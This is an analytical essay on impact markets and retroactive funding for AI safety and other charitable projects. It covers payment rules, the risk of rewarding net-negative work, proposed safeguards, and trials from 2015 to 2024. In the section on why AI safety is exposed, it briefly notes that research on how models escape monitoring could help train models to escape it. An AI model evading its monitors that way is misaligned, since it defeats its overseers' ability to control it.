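Published payment rules address a separate uncertainty about how much buyers will pay for a successful project. In Alexander's 2024 round, Manifold urged potential buyers to write down how they would value projects and how much they expected to pay, but let each buyer decide the valuations. Even investors who trusted every buyer to be honest could therefore badly misjudge the price.

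Alexander suggests that a new funder could build a reputation by giving surprise prizes for past work until investors came to expect them. This could work without a contract, but it would take years, and the early prizes would mostly reward projects that people had finished without expecting payment.

Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* (2026) proposes using ordinary companies instead of certificates. Early funders would buy shares in a company with a charitable purpose, and a large donor would later pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Company law already settles what shareholders own and how the company can pay them. Using shares would therefore remove some doubt about what investors own, but they would still have to trust the donor to pay later.

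### Does private capital add to the total?

The final payment in an impact market still comes from philanthropists or governments. Suppose a foundation commits to paying $1.95 million for each success among 100 studies, and investors put in $10 million. On average ten studies succeed, so two years later the foundation pays $19.5 million. Founders receive $3.9 million of that, and investors receive $15.6 million, which is $5.6 million more than they put in.

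If the foundation had the money all along, it could have started with about $17.7 million, earned 5% a year and paid the same bill. If it had instead spent the $17.7 million on grants at the start, it could have funded 177 studies and produced about 18 successes instead of ten. At equal success rates, a wealthy foundation therefore gives up almost half of its successes by using the market.

The argument is weaker for a donor who will have money later but cannot spend it now, such as the founder of a company that has not yet sold its shares. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding* describes the work as "borrowing" from an anticipated future payment. An ordinary loan would be cheaper if the donor could get one, but they would have to repay it even if every study failed. With certificates, investors bear that risk. The donor gets fewer successes than the same money would buy in two years, but gets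 them sooner, which could matter a great deal for research on AI systems that change quickly.

Private money adds to the total only if investors lose money on average, in effect making an unintended donation, or if the market persuades donors to give more than they otherwise would. Some donors might give more because they like paying for proven results. Drescher wrote in a comment on *Retroactive funding impact quantification and maximization* (2022) that a market would not add more money if it just reallocated what effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their donations, already had. Drescher thinks much of the benefit depends on attracting for-profit money. But profit-seeking investors stay only if somebody repays them, so the final buyers' budget limits how much of their money the market can use.

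### A funder who pays full value

Suppose a successful safety study is worth $5 million to the foundation. Each study then has an expected value of $500,000 and costs $100,000, which leaves an expected gain of $400,000. The price determines who gets that gain. The table shows average gains per study, not adjusted for the two-year wait.

| | Foundation makes a grant | Foundation pays $2 million for a success | Foundation pays $5 million for a success |
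|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundation** | $400,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| **Seed investor** | $0 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| **Founder** | $0 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

A foundation that pays full value for everything it buys is no better off than if it had bought nothing. Grantmakers rely on paying less than that. Alexander mentions an excellent AI safety researcher whose work large foundations might value at $10 million a year, but who earns a six-figure salary. If a market paid for that work according to its value, the cost could rise more than tenfold without any more work being done.

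Supporters of impact markets reply that some of the gain should go to the people who make good projects happen. Higher pay could attract talented people who now choose ordinary businesses. In charity-only markets, investors have to give their profits away, so the money stays in the charitable sector. But the investors choose where it goes, which is still a loss for a foundation that thinks it would choose better.

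A funder could keep the obvious bargains by making grants first and leaving the market only the projects it turned down. Alexander's 2024 round worked roughly this way. An investor who made money in it would have spotted something the grantmaker missed. But a founder who expected a large retroactive payment could deliberately write a weak grant application, finance the project privately and collect the full value later.

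Some potential funders told Alexander that they would pay less than full value. A funder could, for instance, repay the investment in full and then pay only part of any value above it. The condition at the start of this section limits how much a funder can hold back. In the running example, the investor's $60,000 is almost all compensation for waiting. If the foundation cut its payment from $2 million to $1.9 million, an investor who wanted 25% a year would no longer take part.

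### Paying by cost instead of value

Investors in Alexander's 2024 round were told to expect a different rule, under which funders would divide the grant they would have made at the start by the chance of success. If a funder would have given $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for a conference that did go well. On average, the funder spends the same as it would on grants and gets the same value for its money.

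Under this rule, the safety study would bring $1 million if it succeeded. The investor's 80% share would be worth only $80,000 on average, less than the $100,000 it cost. Investors would therefore profit on average only if they could pick studies with a better chance of success than the funder expected, or get the work done for less.

A commenter who had objected to paying full value suggested that a rule like this might solve the problem, then withdrew the suggestion. The rule overpays when the funder would never have made the grant. Suppose a project costs $10 and the funder sees a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value. Its expected value is $1, so the funder turns it down. A better-informed investor pays for it, and it succeeds. Dividing the cost by the funder's 1% estimate gives a payment of $1,000 for a result worth $100.

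Using the investor's estimate would not help much, because the funder can't observe it and the investor would have a reason to understate it. Paying the full $100 would reward the investor's judgement sensibly, but the funder would keep no surplus, which was the original objection.

The cost rule also rewards higher spending. A team that spent $200,000 on the safety study would earn twice as much for the same finding as a team that spent $100,000. A funder could reduce both problems by paying the lower of the result's value and the cost divided by the chance of success. It would still have to check the costs and record its estimate of the chance of success before the work began, which is some of the evaluation work the market was supposed to spare it.

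### Work that would have happened anyway

A retroactive funder can easily pay for results it did nothing to cause. If half the studies it rewards would have succeeded without the promise of payment, each additional success costs $3.9 million instead of $1.95 million. Grants have the same problem, but a grantmaker can ask whether a team has other funding before paying. An open offer to buy successes attracts people who have already raised money elsewhere, since any payment is pure profit for them.

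A reader of Manifund's retrospective objected that most of the work an impact market funds would have happened anyway, and that people will have little incentive to do new work if they aren't certain of being paid. These two problems make each other worse. When investors doubt that the funder will pay, fewer new projects start, so a larger share of the eventual successes comes from teams that would have gone ahead regardless.

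The reader suggested restricting a market to a small group, such as graduates of a particular fellowship, or giving extra money to grantees who had done well. Manifund called both ideas reasonable. But a very narrow market starts to look like an ordinary prize, and a bonus for grantees doesn't reward the people who took the early risk unless they get a share.

Drescher's team tried to get a writing contest to prompt new work by suggesting topics so specific that entrants probably wouldn't have chosen them otherwise. This makes it easier to tell that the prize caused the work, but not whether the work was an improvement, because an entrant might have written about something more important. Drescher noted that asking people what they would have done is also unreliable, because they may exaggerate the market's influence to make their work seem more valuable and keep the programme going.

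A funder could require a safety team to register its certificate before starting a study and to list its other funding. A team with a rich backer could still claim that the backer would have refused to fund the study without the promise of a payment. The funder would have to guess whether this was true, as grantmakers do now.

### Testing the largest estimates of efficiency

Drescher expected impact markets to make some funders ten to a hundred times as efficient, and pointed to another estimate with a median of 500 times. Impact Markets begins with the example of a funder whose grants succeed one time in ten. If the funder paid only for successes, it would save the money it spends on nine grants in ten and the time it spends assessing those projects. But investors have to recover the cost of the failures from the successes, so the funder would spend most of the money it saves on higher prices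 for the successful projects.

The calculation assumes that assessing a project costs as much as the project itself, and that a specialist investor has twice the funder's hit rate. With the safety study's figures, each success would cost the funder $2 million in grants and the investor $1 million. Impact Markets concludes that an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere could wait eight or nine years for the payment.

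That conclusion rests on comparing the $1 million profit with what a single $100,000 investment would have earned. But the investor had to spend $1 million to get one success, so a $2 million payment only doubles the money. At 30% a year, money doubles in about 2.6 years. If the founder keeps 20%, the investor can wait only about 1.8 years, which may be too short even to see how other researchers receive a paper.

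Better selection can also save only so much. If investors in the running example never picked a failure and fully trusted the funder, a success would cost $195,000, about a fifth of its cost under grants. With the doubled hit rate that Drescher assumes, the saving is about 2%. It rises to about half if three conditions hold: assessing each study costs the funder as much as the study itself, investors already know the teams and can skip the assessment, and judging the finished work costs nothing.

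Estimates in the hundreds come from multiplying several large gains. In a later comment, Drescher considered a tenfold increase in seed funding, a tenfold improvement in how investors allocate it and a tenfold gain from economies of scale, which would multiply to 1,000. Drescher thought this method was likely to overestimate because it ignores bottlenecks. The final budget is one, and a shortage of capable research teams would be another.

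Drescher came to prefer comparing investors' success rates with those of existing grantmakers. For the safety study, even if investors fully trusted the funder and had the same assessment costs as a grantmaker, they would have to succeed about twice as often as the grantmaker to match the price of grants.

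## How a market in good outcomes can reward harmful projects

The calculations so far assume that a failed safety study wastes its budget but does no other harm. A failed study could also spread a technique that makes AI systems more dangerous, or lead a developer to rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. An impact certificate is worth nothing after either a harmless failure or a disaster, so its holders profit if a risky project turns out well but lose only what they invested if it turns out badly.

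Drescher called this problem "distribution mismatch" because the range of results for investors doesn't match the range of results for the world. The table compares two studies, and a funder will pay $1 million for either one if it succeeds. The figures exclude the cost of the studies.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| **10% chance** | $10 million of benefit | $10 million of benefit |
| **90% chance** | No effect | $5 million of harm |
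| **Average value to the world** | +$1 million | −$3.5 million |
| **Average payment to certificate holders** | $100,000 | $100,000 |

An investor who cares only about money would pay the same for either certificate, up to about $100,000 minus a discount for risk and delay. If each study costs $50,000, both get funded.

Investors may even prefer the more dangerous version of a project. Suppose the team behind Study B could prevent all the harm by taking precautions that cut its chance of success from 10% to 8%. The average result would improve from a loss of $3.5 million to a gain of $800,000. But the certificate's value would fall from $100,000 to $80,000, so investors would want the team to skip the precautions.

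The problem can also arise when a project will probably succeed. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a malaria project that costs $1 million and usually produces $5 million of benefits, but has a 25% chance of giving people cancer and doing $100 million of harm. On average, it does about $21 million more harm than good. An investor who put in the $1 million would still expect to receive $3.75 million.

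### The 2022 critique

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a writer who posts as Ofer, argues against impact markets on the grounds that a certificate can sell for a high price even if everybody believes the project will do more harm than good on average. Buyers only need to think that the project might turn out well and that somebody would then pay for the certificate.

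The next premise is that the most generous future funder sets the price. If nine foundations refuse to reward a reckless project and a tenth would pay $1 million for it, investors can ignore the nine. The tenth foundation doesn't have to exist yet. In the discussion below the critique, Ofer uses OpenAI as an example, without claiming that it has done more harm than good. If investors had seen a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for OpenAI's certificates, the certificates could have sold for about $100 million at the start, even if everyone then thought creating the company was a mistake.

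Having several funders who might buy protects investors if one withdraws, but it also makes a careless purchase more likely. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of wrongly rewarding a reckless project that got lucky. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 89%.

Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, known as the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether something happens. But a grant requires at least one funder who thinks in advance that the project is a good idea. Ofer points out that a certificate doesn't, because its buyers can be betting that the project will turn out well by luck.

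According to the critique, hindsight will also mislead funders. Once Study B has produced $10 million of benefit, its risks may look smaller than they were. A funder who tries to reward only sensible projects could then pay for a reckless one, and investors who foresee this will pay more for its certificate at the start.

Finally, Cotton-Barratt and Ofer apply the argument to the people who build impact markets. If a market does a lot of good, its founders might later sell certificates for having created it, but they won't have to pay for the damage if it does a lot of harm. They also have to make difficult decisions, such as whom to accept as a funder and which certificates to delete, and the chance of a fortune could bias even careful people. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer therefore ask donors to pay for work on impact markets only in advance, and ask retroactive funders to promise never to reward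 it.

The paper tentatively concluded that launching an impact market would do more harm than good, and that nobody should do so without broad agreement among effective altruists. Its main concerns were markets that nobody can shut down and markets that reward people for recruiting new funders. It still supported research on funding methods and said that impact markets could be very valuable if somebody solved these problems.

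Drescher's team, which had already launched a small market, replied that its members wanted to pay the rent but were not trying to get rich. The team offered to exclude work on impact markets from future prize rounds, although it had accepted some in the current one. But it opposed banning such prizes altogether, because it wanted to pay people who found ways to make the market safer. This is a reasonable use of prizes, but the team could have paid for that work with grants, which wouldn't create the same conflict of interest.

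### Why AI safety is exposed

Safety researchers often study the same things that make AI systems powerful or dangerous. A paper on how models escape monitoring could help developers build better monitors or help somebody train a model to escape them. The critique lists other ways well-meant projects could do harm, including dangerous machine-learning experiments, publicity for hazardous information, and work that speeds up AI development or intensifies competition between laboratories. Commercial safety products can also add to AI's capabilities, but their makers already have customers and investors.

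An impact market could pay for harmful work that nobody can profit from today. Ofer's example is a blog post with an important insight into how to build AGI. A company could use the insight to raise money, but someone who posts it publicly usually can't charge for it. With a certificate, the author could earn a large sum if readers later judged that the post had helped to make AI safe. Ofer expected almost all alignment researchers to agree that a transformative effect from such a post would have more than a 10% chance of being extremely harmful.

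Funders may also be unable to tell good results from bad ones. If a malaria programme gave people cancer, the cases would eventually show up in health records. AI safety has no comparable record, and Ofer notes that people still disagree about whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic was good for the world. A funder might reward a paper because other researchers admired it, years before anybody used its methods to do harm.

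How much this matters depends on how many projects are like Study B. Ofer thinks that most work with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe (one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future) also has a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this view unusual. When she considered specific forum posts, she could usually think of few ways they might do harm, and she remembered only a handful of troubling exceptions.

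If a market funded a mix of studies like A and B, it would do more harm than good once more than 22% of them were like B. Neither side had data on the real share. Ofer expects that share to be higher among projects that get money only because the market exists, since ordinary grantmakers may have turned them down for being dangerous. But grantmakers also miss good projects because they have never heard of the team or can't judge the work, and impact markets are meant to find those projects.

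### Why short selling does not correct the price

A short seller borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back later for less. Short sellers often help lower prices that are too high, so people who expected Study B to do harm might seem able to lower the price of its certificate by shorting it.

Ofer explains why this wouldn't work, using the same 10% chance of a $1 million payment. Someone who sold the whole certificate short for $80,000 would keep that money nine times out of ten. But if the project succeeded, they would have to buy the certificate back for $1 million, losing $920,000. On average, they would lose $20,000. Short selling can bring an inflated price down to $100,000, but it can't make the price reflect the $5 million of harm, because no certificate holder will have to pay for it.

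Short selling is more useful if funders have promised not to reward reckless projects. An investigator who found a hidden danger could sell the certificate short, publish the evidence and profit when the price fell. Drescher hoped her market would attract such people. However, she later wrote in *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally* that even the most successful projects would rarely have certificates worth more than $1 million to $10 million in total, and that only some of these would be available to trade. She thought this was too little to support a futures market, one way to bet against a project.

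### Paying only for projects that were worth the risk

Drescher's main fix is a rule called attributed impact. The funder estimates a project's ex ante value (its expected value before the outcome is known) and its ex post value (its value judged afterwards), and uses the lower one. Study B has an ex ante value of minus $3.5 million, so the funder pays nothing even if the study produces $10 million of benefit. If investors are sure that every funder will follow the rule, Study B's certificate is worthless from the start.

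If the rule literally capped payments, it would also prevent investors from funding good research. In the running example, a successful safety study is worth $5 million to the foundation and has a 10% chance of success, so its ex ante value is $500,000. If the foundation paid no more than that for a success, the seed investor's 80% share would bring in $40,000 on average, much less than the $100,000 the study cost.

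A funder could avoid this by using the ex ante value only to decide whether a project qualifies for payment, and setting the price separately. The funders in Alexander's 2024 round planned something similar. According to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, they would judge finished projects by the criteria they used for proposals, then adjust the payment for the chance of failure. A project they would have rejected as too dangerous would earn nothing, however well it turned out.

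This test still leaves some reward for recklessness. A team could skip precautions as long as its project remained slightly beneficial on average, and investors would gain from the higher chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt and Ofer doubt that funders would apply attributed impact reliably. A simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact you like, is easier to explain and more likely to spread. Drescher's team answered that most effective altruists already believe people should judge an action by its reasonably expected results, and that attributed impact only puts this belief into words. That may be true of the funders the team knew, but investors also have to consider other funders. If investors see a 30% chance that somebody will ignore attributed impact and pay $1 million for Study B's success, its certificate is still worth $30,000. That is too little to fund the $50,000 study, but it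 could fund a cheaper project with the same risks.

A team could also try to get around the rule by selling certificates for a safe project and later adding a dangerous extension. Drescher's team replied that the certificate wouldn't cover the extension, because it would be a different project. Ofer objected that this works only if the certificate describes the work precisely, which is difficult for something like founding an organisation. Drescher's team planned to concentrate on papers, articles and books, which are easier to define.

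A team could also run many risky projects and submit only the successful ones. If it ran twenty projects like Study B, it would on average have two successes to submit, and it could hide the eighteen harmful failures. Funders could require teams to register each project and publish an estimate of its risks before starting. The estimate would also help correct for hindsight, but somebody would have to check it.

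Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that this kind of checking removes part of the benefit of an impact market, which was supposed to spare funders from predicting how projects will turn out. He thinks spotting possible bad effects is probably easier than predicting success. This seems right for a drug with known side effects, but less so for a new idea about how AI systems learn.

### Making investors pay for harm

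Another approach is to make people pay when their projects do harm. A commenter called Harsimony suggested requiring a deposit from everyone who wants a project considered for retroactive funding. They would get it back unless the funder decided that the project did more harm than good. Deposits could start small and rise until few harmful projects remained.

If Study B costs $50,000 to run, a modest deposit of $56,000 would be enough to stop it. Its investors expect an average profit of $50,000, but a 90% chance of losing the deposit would turn that into a small average loss. This assumes the funder always notices the harm. If it noticed only half the time, the deposit would have to be twice as large.

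Deposits work much less well against rare disasters. Suppose a different study costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of producing $10 million of benefit, for which a funder would pay $1 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. On average it does $5 million more harm than good, but its investors expect a profit of $400,000. Because they have only a 1% chance of losing the deposit, it would deter them only if it exceeded $40 million. Hardly anybody could put up that much for a $100,000 study. Requiring it from every team would stop harmless research too, and setting a different deposit for each project would require somebody to estimate the risks in advance.

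Other commenters proposed requiring the founder to buy insurance against all the harm a project caused, as judged afterwards by a trusted board. Insurers would then have a reason to estimate the danger carefully. They would charge at least $4.5 million to cover Study B and $10 million to cover the study with the rare disaster, far more than either could earn for its investors. Insuring Study A would cost very little. The founder would have to buy the policy before starting, because a policy bought after a success would cost almost nothing and would not discourage anyone.

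However, insurers can't pay for the largest disasters. If an insurer had only $20 million to lose, it might insure against the $1 billion disaster for as little as $200,000. The investors would still expect to make $200,000 after paying for the policy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes the same limit for harm done by AI companies, and adds that future generations can't penalise the companies that harmed them. Insurance also fails if a disaster kills everyone, because nobody is left to make a claim.

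Competition between insurers could make this worse, because founders would choose the one that charged least. One commenter warned that markets give the most influence to people with the most extreme beliefs. An insurer that underestimates the risk of common accidents soon loses money, but one that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe might not find out for decades.

A market with deposits or compulsory insurance might also lose business to one without them. In the discussion of the critique, one reader expected traders to move to wherever they could make more money. Another replied that charities and funders would avoid an irresponsible market, leaving traders with nobody to sell to. The reply is plausible if a few careful foundations are the only buyers, but not if anyone can buy.

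### Screening projects and funders

A market's operator could refuse to list dangerous projects. Drescher's team ran its market on a server it controlled, so it could hide or delete certificates or shut the market down. It also offered Cotton-Barratt and Ofer places on a screening committee. After dropping certificates in 2023, the team continued to review every project for possible harm. Its new platform ranked donors by the results of the projects they supported. In the FAQ, the team told evaluators to score a harmful project by how much they would pay a fairy to undo it. A harmful project can therefore lower a donor's score, whereas a certificate's price can't fall below zero.

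Screening can help even when reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 100 teams apply, half with projects like Study A and half with projects like Study B. Funding all of them would do $125 million more harm than good on average. If reviewers rejected 80% of the harmful projects and 10% of the harmless ones, funding the rest would do $10 million more good than harm on average. But if they rejected only 70% of the harmful projects, funding the rest would again do more harm than good.

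Several people suggested letting anyone worried about a project post a warning, which funders could search for before they paid. Ofer replied that people rarely criticise their colleagues' work in public, and that warning about a dangerous experiment could draw attention to the experiment. The market's operator may also hesitate to act on a warning, since deleting a certificate or closing the market can wipe out good-faith investments.

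Critics could instead pay to reduce a harmful project's funding. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) considers this for quadratic funding, a scheme that adds matching money to donations and favours projects with many supporters. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. If another 20 people each paid $1 to oppose it, it would get $6,400. The project's funding would then reflect some of the harm it does. However, according to the paper, allowing these negative contributions can leave good projects underfunded. Opponents also have to know about the danger and be able to pay, which rules out people who aren't born yet.

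An operator could control the buyers too, by accepting only funders who agree to reject reckless projects. Keeping the list short reduces the chance of a careless purchase, but it also makes investors more dependent on those few funders, so investors may demand higher payments. The operator also can't stop outsiders from offering rewards. Drescher's team pointed out that anybody with money and a large Twitter following could already pay people for anything, including guides to growing viruses.

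### Do prizes and start-ups have the same flaw?

Drescher's team described an impact market as a kind of prize contest. Prizes have long rewarded people for results without charging them for harm, and the team said this didn't seem to routinely cause catastrophes. It compared giving up on impact markets to giving up on self-driving cars because someone could confuse them by altering street signs. The team also thought investors would rarely put much money into a project unless it clearly matched what major funders had said they wanted.

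Start-up finance has the same flaw. Investors in a company can make many times their money, but limited liability caps their losses. One reader argued that it was unfair to demand special safeguards from impact markets but not from ordinary investors, and added that buyers in an impact market would at least be trying to do good. Another reader noted that societies accept limited liability because they would otherwise get too few new businesses, and thought that without similar protection there might also be too few new charitable projects.

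Cotton-Barratt replied that start-ups usually get feedback as they grow. A company that sells a bad product tends to stop growing, and people it harms can sue. He was most worried about projects whose effects last even if nobody repeats them, such as publishing a dangerous idea. In a field where results take years to judge, many people might copy a risky approach before anyone knew whether funders would reward it. He was more open to markets for work that people can repeat and expand gradually.

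Ofer also feared that impact markets would change who works on the most important problems. Many of these fields now attract people who sincerely want to do good, but a market could attract people looking for risky bets with large payoffs. He added that even if the same flaw exists elsewhere, that doesn't justify spreading it to work that commercial investors currently ignore.

The comparison with start-ups is most reassuring for projects that could raise commercial money anyway. If investors would already fund a company to build a more capable AI system, a certificate adds little to its incentive. The comparison is less reassuring for exploratory safety research with no product to sell, which most needs an impact market. *What happened to impact markets?* proposes replacing certificates with shares in ordinary companies, which would give victims a company to sue. But limited liability would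 still protect shareholders from damages beyond what the company could pay.

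## What trials of impact markets have found

Since 2015, donors and start-ups have run several small trials of impact markets, but most left out an important part of the design. Some had no investors, and in others investors could only give their winnings to charity. A 2023 round for forecasting projects came closest to a full test because investors used their own money and could keep what they earned. Those investors lost at least 19% as a group.

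| Trial | Projects | Money from investors | Money paid for results | What investors got | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact Purchase, 2015** | 8 offered in the first round, 2 bought | None | $5,000 before the last round | No seed investors | Mixed |
| **EA Forum contest, 2022** | 20 valid entries | None allowed | Budget of about $10,000 | No seed investors | Mixed, including AI |
| **Forecasting round, 2023** | 18 funded | $33,220 | About $31,000 | Cash, at an overall loss | Forecasting |
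| **Shares in AI essay prizes, 2023** | 12 listed | No total given | No winning essays | Nothing from the prizes | AI |
| **ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24** | 9 listed | None | $6,000 in prizes | No investors | China |
| **Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24** | 12 paid | No total given | $16,000 | No total given | Tools and projects for Manifold's users |
| **Alexander's grants round, 2024** | 12 funded | About $50,000, a third of it supplied by a donor | No total given | Money for charity only | Mixed, including AI safety |

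### Paying for finished work without investors

Christiano first tested his idea with Katja Grace, who also studies the risks of AI. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, they announced ten rounds of $1,000 each for 2015. Sellers had already done the work, so nobody needed to advance them money.

The Impact Purchase's first round attracted eight submissions, according to its *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of Ben Kuhn's blog post on whether donation matching works. Kuhn wrote in *Explaining impact purchases* that readers should now consider his post only half as much of a good deed. Christiano and Grace also paid $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of a popular Harry Potter fan fiction.

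To value the post, the buyers estimated that effective altruists and related groups moved $500,000 a year through donation matching. They thought a full understanding of matching would add $6,000 a year, Kuhn had supplied a thirtieth of that understanding, and the benefit would last three years. Multiplying the last three figures gives $600. The buyers used this result only to compare the post with other projects, so an error that affected every project equally wouldn't matter. But if Kuhn had supplied a tenth of the understanding, his post would have been worth three times as much compared with the others.

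The evaluators skipped three of the eight submissions, which involved teaching, mentoring and arranging translations. In two of these cases, they couldn't easily separate the seller's contribution from other people's. They also found it hard to evaluate work accurately without spending more time than a $1,000 round justified. They expected this to get easier once buyers had past prices to compare, which didn't yet exist for research blog posts.

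Two other people bought certificates in the third round. One paid a price that valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $50,000, while the price Christiano and Grace paid valued it at $119,000. An investor who had seen the group's results could still have been wrong by more than half about what a retroactive funder would pay.

Before the last round, Christiano and Grace had spent only half of their $10,000 and were getting few new applicants. *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015) simplified the process. Sellers could apply with a one-sentence description and a price, and the buyers would investigate only the most promising offers.

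Drescher's team ran a similar trial in 2022. Drescher and Brooks offered about $10,000 for posts on the EA Forum. Because of securities law, they told authors not to take money from investors. Authors could enter posts they had published in the month before the contest was announced or write new ones in the month after.

Dawn Drescher's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reports that only three of the 20 valid entries were new, although the team had expected about 40% to be. The team was fairly sure the contest had caused those three, but it can't have caused the other 17.

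Drescher concluded that impact markets need seed investors, partly because an author who sells shares cheaply before starting probably needs the money. Such a sale is a useful but unreliable sign that the work depends on the market, because an author who could pay for the work may still sell shares to avoid bearing all the risk.

The team offered to buy 20% of the impact of each post it chose, at a price based on the cost of commissioning something as good. Most authors accepted, which surprised Drescher because earlier sellers had wanted much more. One of the posts was about how slowly good conversations about AGI were spreading among machine-learning researchers. The team excluded another post because Drescher thought it might do slightly more harm than good.

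Drescher's later platform, GiveWiki, doesn't test investor interest either, because it ranked donors instead of selling certificates. A highly ranked donor might influence other donors but wouldn't be repaid.

Optimism's token rounds show that a payer can run retroactive funding on a larger scale. But Optimism had a direct interest in the software it rewarded, whereas a foundation that funds safety research is mostly paying to benefit other people.

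### The 2023 forecasting round

In March 2023, accredited investors put $33,220 into 18 forecasting projects through the market that Alexander ran with Manifold. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy its certificate at the median valuation. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that only one project would have made money for its investors at those prices.

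That project was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its founder, Max Morawski, expected about ten students but got 60. An investor had bought the whole certificate for $300 and received $7,500, or 25 times the investment. Morawski had kept no share, so he earned nothing, although Alexander offered to discuss covering some of his other expenses.

Alexander and Manifund co-founder Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, a forecasting tournament for students and a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold. Each certificate ended up worth $9,200. The higher offers added $10,000 to the total payment and made both projects profitable for their investors.

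The organisers paid about $31,000 in total, but some of it went to founders who had kept shares. The founders of the tournament and the betting tool received $4,324 between them, which left at most $26,800 for investors who had put in $33,220. Investors therefore lost at least 19% of their money, and would have lost at least 36% without the higher offers. Their result also depended heavily on Morawski's course, since they lost at least 41% on the other 17 projects even with the higher offers.

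The investors' choices often didn't match the judges' preferences. The project that raised the most, $8,000, was a plan to subsidise betting on Polymarket, another prediction-market site. It worked as intended, but the judges saw little need for it. Chen pointed out in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that a member of the founder's family had supplied $7,400 of the money. The investment was therefore weak evidence that outside investors had misjudged the project. Excluding that $7,400, investors put about $26,000 into the round.

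The market also failed to raise any money for the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its founder had valued it at $20,000, which investors thought was too much. He built it with his own money, and the judges liked the result, valuing it at $6,000. With an ordinary grant, he could have asked for what the website cost to build, without having to guess what it would be worth.

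Judges could disagree widely even after seeing the work. Devansh Mehta was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. One judge valued the project at $50,000, but the other four recommended relatively low amounts, and the median was $1,000. The project was hard to judge partly because Mehta hadn't finished it, so the judges had to predict how it would turn out, much as a grantmaker would. Alexander offered to wait and pay up to $10,000 if it succeeded, or nothing if it failed. Judges of safety research would often face the same problem after six months.

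A reader suggested that the judges publish a short first impression of every project before investors bid. This might have discouraged the Polymarket investment by showing investors what the buyers wanted. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that his previous grants round had received 500 applications, and that commenting on that many would take longer than judging them in the usual way. He hoped a larger market would have many buyers with well-known preferences, so investors wouldn't need comments from each one.

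Chen also had a conflict of interest because he had invested in the betting tool, then judged it and helped pay for its certificate. Alexander decided not to worry about this, partly because the round was a test and partly because Chen was still giving away more money than he received. In a larger market, a judge who could raise the value of their own investment would be a more serious problem.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten, and Chen gave it six. The organisers had shown they could run the market and pay everyone, and some of the projects were good. But the results moved Chen towards thinking that early projects might do better with an organisation that selects them carefully, as the start-up accelerator Y Combinator does. He also thought admitting only accredited investors might have kept out many people with good judgement.

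### Essay prizes and the Manifold Community Fund

Of the smaller rounds, Manifund's market in shares of Open Philanthropy's AI essay prizes was the closest to AI safety. Manifund received few submissions through its website and none of them won, so anyone who bought shares in those essays received no prize money (Manifund, 2024). Manifund blamed this partly on not arranging an official partnership with Open Philanthropy in time.

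It did partner with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, on its next essay contest, which offered $6,000 in prizes for bold predictions about China's future. Competitors found the certificates confusing, and no investors took part. The partnership also created extra work because the two organisations had to coordinate.

From November 2023 to February 2024, the Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of the prediction-market site. The organisers used it to test several changes to the design:

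- **Monthly offers.** Judges offered to buy certificates every month, but nobody accepted until the final round. The earlier offers covered only work already done, so holders expected to get more by waiting. The judges' comments were still useful to founders.
- **Automated trading.** Manifund added software that always quoted a price, so traders no longer had to find each other. Trading increased, but the prices were too high. Manifund thought this might be because people who didn't already own a certificate couldn't bet against it.
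- **Fixed prices.** Founders set the price of their shares and the amount they wanted to raise, instead of holding an auction. This was meant to be simpler, but it caused more confusion. Founders had to choose between asking for more money and having a better chance of raising any.

Manifold's staff found the evaluations slow and not much fun. Fewer of them took part each month, and they finished the last set a month late. Investors were also less interested than the organisers had hoped, and the best projects received no money at the start. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

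### The 2024 round

Alexander's 2024 grants round gave investors access to much wealthier buyers. The five possible buyers together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but they hadn't committed any particular sum to certificates.

Alexander first gave ordinary grants worth $1.35 million to 33 projects. Applicants he turned down could try to raise money on the market. Astral Codex Ten reported that about 140 of them were interested and qualified, but only 44 had signed the necessary documents when the market opened. The number of proposals later rose to more than 50.

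Investors put about $50,000 in total into 12 of these projects. They bought roughly a quarter of the certificates, at prices that implied a combined value of about $200,000 for the 12 projects. To break even, they needed the eventual buyers to value the projects at that amount too.

About a third of the $50,000, or roughly $17,000, came from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi, rather than from the people who chose the investments. Halfway through the round, Manifund noticed that the market was getting little attention, so it recruited 24 volunteers to invest $500 each of Makiievskyi's money. He added $5,000 to one volunteer's budget after noticing how thoughtful that person's comments were. The remaining $33,000 or so came from everyone else.

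The volunteers were easier to find than investors with their own money. Manifund received 26 applications within a few days. The volunteers wrote detailed comments, and those who answered a survey rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. But some found the auction and the payment rules extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Their enthusiasm suggests that people may enjoy choosing charitable projects with somebody else's money, but it doesn't show that they would risk their own.

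One of the projects with an ordinary grant, an attempt to build drones that kill mosquitoes, attracted more than $2,500 from ten donors after a video of it spread on Twitter. The donors could not expect to be paid if it succeeded. Manifund had hoped that a project on the impact market would generate similar excitement.

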